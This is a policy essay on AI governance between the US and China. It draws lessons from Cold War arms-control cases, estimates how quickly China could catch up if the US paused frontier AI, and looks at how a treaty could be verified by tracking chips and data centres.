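In their talks on AI, neither the United States nor China has yet given anything up to see how the other would respond. Amodei disagrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum about whether one country's restraint would influence its rival. The best evidence comes from arms control during the Cold War. American and Soviet leaders several times stopped a dangerous activity without an agreement, and historians can now read how the other side interpreted the decision.

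### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a method for getting rivals to answer restraint with restraint in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports a talk to students in which he found hope in the arms race, because each great power was used to matching the other's moves and so might match a conciliatory one.

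Osgood called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a limited concession, carries it out, and invites its rival to make a matching one. It takes a bigger step if the rival does, and can withdraw the concession if not. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step has to be small enough not to endanger the country, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

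It is hard to make a concession that is both safe and convincing to a rival. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, conclude that rivals are more likely to match a step that requires sacrifice and is difficult to reverse. A concession that a government can easily cancel is safe, but it looks like propaganda to the other side.

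In an article on GRIT, Bidgood notes that by 1980 Osgood had ten criteria, which did much more than his earlier version to protect the first mover against a rival that cheats. She also cites an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies. A rival that behaves well over small concessions may still cheat over large ones, because it has more to gain.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

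The Soviet Union moved first on nuclear testing, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its tests. It had just finished a series of them, so it gave up little by stopping. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the announcement put President Eisenhower under great political pressure because people around the world feared radioactive fallout.

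In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most nuclear tests. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through some last tests that autumn before they stopped.

The moratorium lasted almost three years. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, ended it on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. American intelligence agencies judged a week later that the Soviet military had wanted to test warheads for missile defence and that Moscow had been preparing its test sites for many months (Office of the Historian, *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). The Pentagon had also been pressing for new tests, and Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume them.

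President Kennedy restarted underground tests within weeks but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Kennedy made his own first move on 10 June 1963, when he promised in a speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. He gave up little, since the last American atmospheric tests had ended the previous autumn and he could still test underground. Even so, one newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed only 21 days after the final talks began, according to ADST (2016), which collects diplomats' recollections.

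Bunn believes Kennedy's halt led directly to the treaty and started a series of matching steps, including cuts in military budgets and in the production of material for bombs. Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

But the speech can't have caused the talks. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Kennedy announced in it that they would soon begin. The Cuban missile crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war the previous October. Khrushchev also hated the idea of foreign inspectors, and a ban that left out underground tests didn't require any. Burr and Montford add that he wanted to isolate China, which was determined to test. Kennedy's promise probably made it easier for the two leaders to reach an agreement they both already wanted.

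### The moratorium that Reagan didn't join

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He renewed the halt several times and kept it up for about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

Bidgood and Revill found several reasons for the American refusal. Many of President Reagan's officials remembered how the last moratorium had ended, and Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on the Soviet Union, recalled that they were determined "never to be taken in again". The United States was also modernising its nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would stop America from catching up. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev had also written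 to Reagan only a day before telling the world, which made the offer look like a publicity stunt.

In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors look into suspected cheating if the United States joined the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Time reported that the offer made the administration listen, but Reagan decided later that month that America had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. FBIS (1986), an American government service that monitored foreign media, reported that by the following August Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the halt to his own public, which suggests that an unanswered concession can weaken the leader who makes it.

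The moratorium did have some delayed effects. American and Soviet experts began meeting about nuclear tests in July 1986, and in 1988 the two countries ran a joint experiment in measuring each other's explosions. Two older treaties limiting the size of tests took effect in 1990. Alan Collins, a scholar whom Bidgood and Revill quote, thinks Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western distrust. A country that paused AI development might not be able to wait several years for similar effects.

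### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. He promised to do this whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev responded with similar pledges only eight days later.

Bush was mostly giving up weapons that his armed forces no longer wanted. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and precise conventional weapons had just proved effective in the Gulf War. The military chiefs had prepared a bolder plan than the one Bush announced, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

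Moscow had more urgent reasons to get rid of such weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and nuclear weapons were scattered across a country that was breaking up. Sokov and Potter write that an opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. The economy was also in crisis, and a Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles.

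Gorbachev's outlook mattered too. Bush telephoned him before the broadcast, but Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior officials doubted the American offer was genuine. Gorbachev had to persuade them, and a more suspicious leader might have shared their doubts.

Sokov and Potter estimate that the two sides withdrew at least 25,000 weapons, more than under any treaty. But neither side could inspect the other, and they disagreed about what they had promised. Both had promised to put some weapons in "central storage", which the Americans took to mean a place far from the ships and missiles that could use them, while the Russians included stores at naval bases.

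Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty with inspections, but the United States wasn't ready to negotiate one and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. Russia said in 2004 that it no longer considered itself bound by the informal cuts, although it seems to have completed them. When President Obama suggested another informal reduction in 2013, Russia refused unless the two countries also dealt with missile defence and conventional weapons. By then Russia was no longer desperate for money or afraid of losing control of its arsenal.

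Gorbachev's reply to Bush also included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time, members of both parties in Congress responded by proposing an American halt, which Bush signed into law in October 1992. The United States hasn't tested since. Soviet restraint gave American opponents of testing a better argument in Congress, which could overrule a reluctant president. Alexander hopes that American restraint on AI would help cautious Chinese officials in the same way, but they would have to persuade Xi or the people around him.

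### The germ weapons treaty that Moscow broke

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. Scientists had campaigned against American policy on chemical and biological weapons, and one of their petitions had 5,000 signatures. Nixon's science advisers also told him that germs were slow, unreliable and of little use on a battlefield. The United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence, so it lost very little by giving up biological ones.

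The United States then destroyed its stocks, publicised the work and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, and it greatly expanded the programme after signing the treaty. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, revealed the scale of the programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted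 in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

Soviet leaders may have thought the Americans were cheating too. Bidgood and Revill cite later interviews with senior Russian scientists suggesting that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances. Opening one building to visitors couldn't prove that no other laboratory was making weapons.

Soviet cheating on biological weapons is the most worrying precedent for AI. A biological weapons programme can look like ordinary medical research, and a dangerous training run can look like a harmless one. The United States came to little harm during nearly twenty years of Soviet cheating only because its nuclear weapons made a germ attack suicidal. A country that gave up advanced AI while its rival secretly built it might have no similar protection.

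### China's record

China refused to sign the 1963 test ban because it thought, largely correctly, that the treaty was aimed at keeping it from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy's advisers had even discussed military action with the Soviet Union against China's nuclear programme. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980, six years after France stopped, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). When Washington protested against one of these tests in 1976, a Chinese diplomat answered that the United States "had no credentials" to complain.

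American and Russian restraint didn't stop China from testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s either. China kept testing for almost four years after the American halt became law, and signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996 only after finishing its tests.

China had not caught up with the United States when it signed, although these cases suggest that Beijing accepts limits only after catching up. It had carried out far fewer tests and had far fewer warheads. It seems to have stopped when it had enough for its own purposes, which didn't require matching the United States.

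China has also offered restraint that the United States didn't match. On the day of its first nuclear test, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise gave up little, because China had hardly any, and nobody can verify what a government will do in a future war. But China also kept its arsenal to a few hundred warheads for decades, when it could have built many more. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, argues in Bidgood and Revill's study that other governments should ask Beijing what would make the promise credible instead of dismissing it.

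American nuclear cuts haven't brought China into arms control. The United States reduced its stockpile from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 in 2023. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's grew from just over 200 to more than 600 between 2020 and 2024. Beijing says that the United States and Russia must cut much further before it joins them. The United States still had a very large lead after its cuts, so Beijing could say that Washington had given up nothing that mattered. China held only one round of talks with the United States, in November 2023, before suspending them over Taiwan.

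A more recent American step had a similar result. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out tests in which a missile destroys a satellite. It hadn't destroyed one since 2008, so it gave up little. Dozens of countries made the same promise, but China didn't, and it voted against a United Nations resolution supporting the idea. China objected that the resolution covered only one kind of space weapon.

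If Beijing wants AI mainly for factories and public services, it may decide fairly soon that its models are good enough, and then accept a ceiling somewhat above them. If it wants AI for military power, it may not be satisfied until it catches up with the United States. American officials can't tell from the AI Plus plan alone which is true.

### What these cases suggest for AI

In each of these cases, the country that moved first gave up fairly little, so how much it gave up can't alone explain why some first moves worked. The rival's own reasons for matching the move explain more.

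| First move | Could the rival check it? | The rival's own reasons to match it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Mostly | Public fear of fallout | Matched, until Moscow resumed in 1961 |
| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | Yes | Fear after Cuba, and a wish to isolate China | Treaty within eight weeks |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Only in part | Weak | Treaty, which Moscow broke |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Mostly | Weak, because America wanted to test new weapons | Not matched |
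| Bush's withdrawals, 1991 | Only in part | Fear of losing control of weapons, and lack of money | Matched within eight days |
| American pledge on satellites, 2022 | Yes | Weak | China refused |

Visibility matters less for whether a rival reciprocates restraint than for whether that restraint lasts. Moscow matched Bush's withdrawals even though it could not fully check them, while Reagan could see that the Soviet Union had stopped testing and still refused to do the same. Once restraint is in place, visibility affects how soon a breach is detected. A large nuclear test shakes the ground or leaves fallout, so Washington knew at once when Moscow ended the moratorium in 1961, but it took much longer to learn about the Soviet germ weapons.

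Going first with restraint works best in what game theorists call an assurance game, because it can show a nervous rival that trust is reasonable. It won't stop a rival that would prefer to race anyway. So the prospects for mutual restraint on AI depend on how much Beijing fears the technology for its own reasons, and Xi's warnings about keeping AI under human control are at least a hopeful sign.

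Xi's economic position gives less reason for hope. Gorbachev could save money by scrapping weapons, but Chinese companies expect to make money from AI, so restraint would cost them income. The United States has the same problem. Khrushchev's example suggests that a leader's outlook can change quickly after a scare. In 1961 he broke a moratorium and tested the largest bomb ever built, and less than two years later he signed a test ban. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect on Xi or an American president, but relying on one would be reckless.

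The timing of an American offer would matter too. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to move first when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their weapons. If an American company finished a very powerful model and then called for a pause, Beijing could object, as Reagan did to the Soviet test moratorium in 1985, that the other side had finished its own work and wanted to stop its rival from catching up. An American offer would be more convincing if it let China reach the same level, or if it also restricted the use of models that American companies already had.

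The biggest difference from the Cold War is how far a failed attempt at restraint would set the United States back. After Moscow resumed testing in 1961, Kennedy waited almost eight months before testing in the atmosphere again, and the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. America's lead in AI may be only several months. If the United States stopped all frontier training for as long as Kennedy waited, it could lose its whole lead before resuming.

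None of these governments gave up a main source of its strength and then saw its rival do the same. The cases therefore don't support a unilateral halt to frontier training to persuade China, but they give some support to smaller steps. Washington could, for example, require American companies to test their models for weapons knowledge and loss of control, publish most of the methods, and invite Beijing to add similar tests to its own compulsory standard. It should tell Beijing privately first, so the offer doesn't look like a stunt. China's standards are public, so Washington could see whether Beijing had changed the rules, though not whether Chinese companies obeyed them.

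If China agreed, Washington could propose something harder, such as a shared ceiling on the largest training runs. If China ignored the offer, the United States would still have a useful safety rule. In 1991, Bush similarly chose withdrawals that he thought were worth making even if Gorbachev did nothing.

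## How long a leader that slowed down would stay ahead

How much the United States would lose by slowing down first would depend on how quickly China caught up. If China were six months behind and kept up its pace, it would match today's American models in six months. But its pace might change if American companies stopped. Chinese companies would slow down as they ran out of American advances to copy, though their growing supply of chips would speed them up. The catch-up time could therefore be longer or shorter than the lead, and nobody can measure it until a leader stops.

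### The gap between the models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on a single index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More recently, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones.

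The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured larger gaps. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model only four months older.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the second result is probably the better guide to the gap.

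Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, made the gap look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never took full control of a target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

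The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI improves more in a month than it used to. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lead in months stays the same.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap depends on whether one compares the Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a line drawn through all of them. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of only 3 per cent. A small percentage can still mean many months if both countries' models are close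 to the top of the scale.

These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company with a better unreleased model is further ahead than they show.

### Chips and data centres

The gap in hardware is much wider. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI measures capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 for the Chinese site, and Epoch AI gives 1.1 million for Colossus 2.

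The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site with 7 per cent of the record is a little over two years behind. Horinger is also growing more slowly than its American rivals. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's planned Hyperion site should have 3.7 million. Horinger would then have less than 4 per cent of the leader's capacity.

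One site doesn't show how much compute a whole country has, and China's total is harder to estimate. Alexander's figure of a tenfold American advantage dates from November 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Researchers have a fair idea of how many chips China makes and imports, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May 2026 that nobody had published how much compute Chinese companies rented from data centres abroad.

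That omission matters because Nvidia chips rented abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to The Information, cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. Renting helps explain why China is only about six months behind in its models when it is two years behind in its largest data centres. Copying and more efficient methods probably explain much of the rest.

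China can't close the hardware gap soon with its own chips, because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a very fast kind that China makes in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, those figures give Nvidia about 200 times as much computing power in new chips. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, but it would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

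### What chip sales and smuggling would change

Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei would then have as much memory as Nvidia, but its chips would produce far less computing power with it.

Legal sales of finished chips could change the balance much faster. The Institute for Progress thought such sales might leave a two-to-one advantage, which by Alexander's conversion would be worth a lead of only about four to seven months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would equal about 37 Horingers.

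Sales on that scale haven't happened, because Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. The United States has also restricted the chips they rent. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers of American chips to a data centre abroad need a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. That threshold is less than 1 per cent of Horinger's capacity. Existing operators have 90 days to apply. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the news coverage, says that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

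The first effects may already be visible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 might then appear in mid-2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. Both forecasts were made within days of the rule, and Moonshot has already rented more chips in Europe.

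### How a follower learns from the leader

Diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from leader to follower, often happens openly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all chatbots, in 2017. Even if the leader keeps a method secret, the results can show rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining its training method. DeepSeek published a similar model and its own method four months later, and American companies could then learn from DeepSeek.

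Knowledge also moves with people. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, hired the researcher Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025. Some people take documents with them. In 2024, American prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using distillation, or training on a better model's answers, in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In September Anthropic said it had seen almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, saying the performance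 came from the company's own improvements to the model's design.

American companies have got better at stopping distillation. Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, and one source told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were partly to blame. If so, Z.ai was getting something from distillation that it couldn't easily replace. But 陳 reports that Moonshot has responded by turning to models from Google and Meta, so a few companies can't end the practice alone.

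Open-weight releases also spread Chinese models to other countries. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. Once a Chinese company builds a dangerous model and releases its weights, many other people will have that model too. An American pause would delay this only by slowing the Chinese company down.

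### Catching a leader that stops

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what happens when a leader stops and its follower doesn't. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale that starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower starts six months behind, and its speed is the sum of its own research and what it learns from the leader:

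dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − B)

B is the follower's capability, F is the leader's and t is time in months. The first term is the follower's progress from its own research. It starts at a rate of a and speeds up as the follower acquires more compute (e^(γt)) and as its better models help with the research (φ(B)/φ(0)). The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap each month. It drops to zero if the follower takes the lead.

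A simpler version, in which the follower's own research never speeds up, shows why catching up takes longer than the length of the lead. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind and has been keeping pace with the leader at 100 points every six months, or about 17 a month. About 13 of those come from learning from the leader and 3 or 4 from its own research. When the leader stops, the gap starts to close, so the follower has less left to learn from the leader each month. After six months it is still 31 points behind and has slowed to about 7 or 8 points a month, so it needs another six months to catch up.

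The full model also gives 12 months, with 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion. However, the 12 months are an assumption and not a discovery. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. If the follower does more of its own research, it catches up sooner:

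| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Speed of its own research, compared with the leader's | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 |

A follower with equal compute needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader the previous six months, and it doesn't depend on the leader to do so. It is faster because it starts with as many chips as the leader has now and keeps adding more, while the leader had fewer chips during those six months.

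China doesn't have equal compute, but the first row looks too optimistic as well. In the model, four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research, so a country with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would have a speed of 0.13. If Alexander's estimate was right, China had about 10 per cent, which would give it a speed of about 0.32. By the figures in the table, it would catch a stopped leader in eight or nine months. The 12-month figure holds only if Chinese companies get much less research out of each chip.

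The model also leaves out the theft of a finished AI system, which could close the whole gap at once. A leader with poor security might have no catch-up time.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for much longer. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main case, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on making models more capable, but it could cut that share to 0.86 per cent without ever losing the lead. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute, the minimum would be about 5 per cent by the same formula. Even if the leader stays ahead, slowing down narrows its lead, so a full stop later would have to be shorter.

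Washington could also stay ahead longer by slowing the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. In the table above, by contrast, less diffusion means a faster catch-up, because the follower makes up for the lost copying with more research of its own. Z.ai's delays suggest that Chinese companies can't yet do that easily.

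### Safety rules that could make things worse

Gan also tests several rules that a leading country might impose while its rival races. If neither country restrains itself, the main scenario ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. Some rules reduce that risk a lot, but two increase it.

| Rule in the leading country | Risk of catastrophe if the danger ends when either country finishes | Risk if both countries carry on to the end |
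|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 99% |
| A 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customer services | 57% | 99% |
| A 12-month pause with no safety research | 71% | 96% |
| AI research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe | 97% | 99% |

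The two harmful rules are the ceiling on monthly risk and the limit to older models. Both would make the leader's own AI safer if it had no rival. They do harm in the first column because they slow the leader most near the end, when its models are very powerful. The follower then nearly catches up and runs equally dangerous systems with less safety research behind them. The follower's AI accounts for 13 percentage points of the risk with no rule and 47 with the ceiling.

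Some proposals before Congress could work similarly. For example, if government testers under the SAFE AI Act took months to clear each AI system for internal use, researchers would have to keep working with older ones. Under the rules that help most in the model, companies either put a large share of compute into safety research throughout, or pause early and use the time for safety research. In this model, as in Grace's, changing what companies work on helps more than simply stopping them.

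However, the finding that some rules do harm depends on the assumption, used in the first column, that all danger disappears once either country reaches 1, perhaps because the winner's AI can protect everyone. A delay then does harm because it gives the follower more time to cause a disaster. If both countries carry on to the end instead, the risk ceiling is no worse than having no rule, and the limit to older models is slightly better. But the 12-month pause achieves much less, because the follower's AI remains dangerous. The risk with the pause falls from 94 to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

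Most of the inputs are also judgements. The 18-month schedule and the 75 per cent risk of catastrophe for a leader without a rival come from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, that safety research progresses half as fast in the follower, and that three-quarters of the leader's risk comes in the second half of the capability scale. He calls the result a scenario, not an estimate. The six-month lead has the best support, since it is close to what CAISI and Epoch AI have measured. The two rules backfire because they slow the leader most when a close rival is most dangerous, and that reasoning is much more reliable than the percentages.

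### How much delay the lead could pay for

With favourable inputs, the United States could stop frontier development for about a year before China caught up, or 15 months if it also halved the rate of diffusion. If its lead were six months and China had a tenth of its compute, it could stop for eight or nine months. In the worst case, the two countries have equal compute and the lead is four months, the smallest that Epoch AI has recorded. By Gan's formula, China would then catch up in about three months. Large chip sales to China would move the United States towards that case.

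These figures are upper limits, because a country that waited until the last day would have no lead left when it restarted. The lead shrinks fastest at the beginning, when the follower has the most to copy. In the simpler version of the 12-month case, half the gap closes in less than four months. Amodei suggested taking six months for care, but he was imagining a two-year lead. After six months in the 12-month case, less than a third of the gap would remain. In the worst case, China would by then have been ahead for about three months.

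A long unilateral halt would therefore risk losing the lead even if the most optimistic estimate is right. The testing and disclosure laws that Alexander estimated would cause a delay of a few days wouldn't endanger the lead under any of the estimates. Slowing development and putting the spare compute into safety research is riskier than those laws but less risky than a long halt. The leader seems able to do this and stay ahead as long as China depends heavily on copying, but the risk grows as China does more of its own research.

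If Washington tried a short halt, it could track how fast the gap was closing. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release, so the government could limit the halt to two or three months and extend it only if new Chinese models were still far enough behind. But those tests would miss any model a Chinese company didn't release, and a company about to overtake the United States would have a good reason to withhold one.

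## Whether an agreement could be checked and would last

A Chinese company about to overtake its American rivals could hide its best model, and a government that had signed an agreement could hide a whole research programme. If the United States broke a treaty, an engineer might tell a newspaper, an opposition senator might hold hearings, or a judge might order the release of documents. Nobody in China could safely do any of these things, so the United States would have to find a Chinese breach itself.

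### Secrecy on both sides

This difference is smaller than it looks, because American secrets can also last for years. The National Security Agency began listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants in 2001, and The New York Times revealed it only in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. The government would also classify a secret AI project, and staff who talked about it would risk prison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also cites reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

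Outsiders can learn a good deal about China without a free press there. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction near the desert city of Yumen. But a silo is much easier to recognise than a forbidden training run. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme only when a defector revealed it, 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons.

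Beijing would also have reason to worry about cheating. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China and each country hides 1 per cent of its chips, the secret American project will be ten times as large as the Chinese one.

The asymmetry matters most for methods that depend on people talking. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential whistleblower programmes and look for ways to protect whistleblowers from a government that wants to silence them. A Chinese engineer who came forward would still risk her freedom, and perhaps her family's, if that protection failed. The United States would therefore want to rely more on counting and monitoring chips than on Chinese informants.

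### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small ones. But every site needs AI chips, which come from very few factories.

New chips would be easier to track because few companies are involved in making the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory, then follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to its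 installation in a declared data centre. They would have to do the same for chips made in China's own factories.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that monitoring chip factories would be a strong part of the system. Governments could stop production at any factory whose output inspectors couldn't track, and factories for leading AI chips are currently too large and complicated to build in secret.

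Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

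Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. A treaty would have to let owners declare smuggled chips without punishment. Otherwise, even owners with no interest in building superintelligence would have a reason to hide them.

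Each country would then list its data centres. Inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Scher and colleagues consider starting with the largest sites. Countries would declare those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would give inspectors a manageable start, but it would give anyone cheating more time to hide smaller collections of chips.

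Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place while the chip worked somewhere else.

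Governments would also search for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site's cooling equipment often reveals it, but only if the site is large.

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Electricity used | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
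| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A container 12 metres long with ordinary air conditioning |

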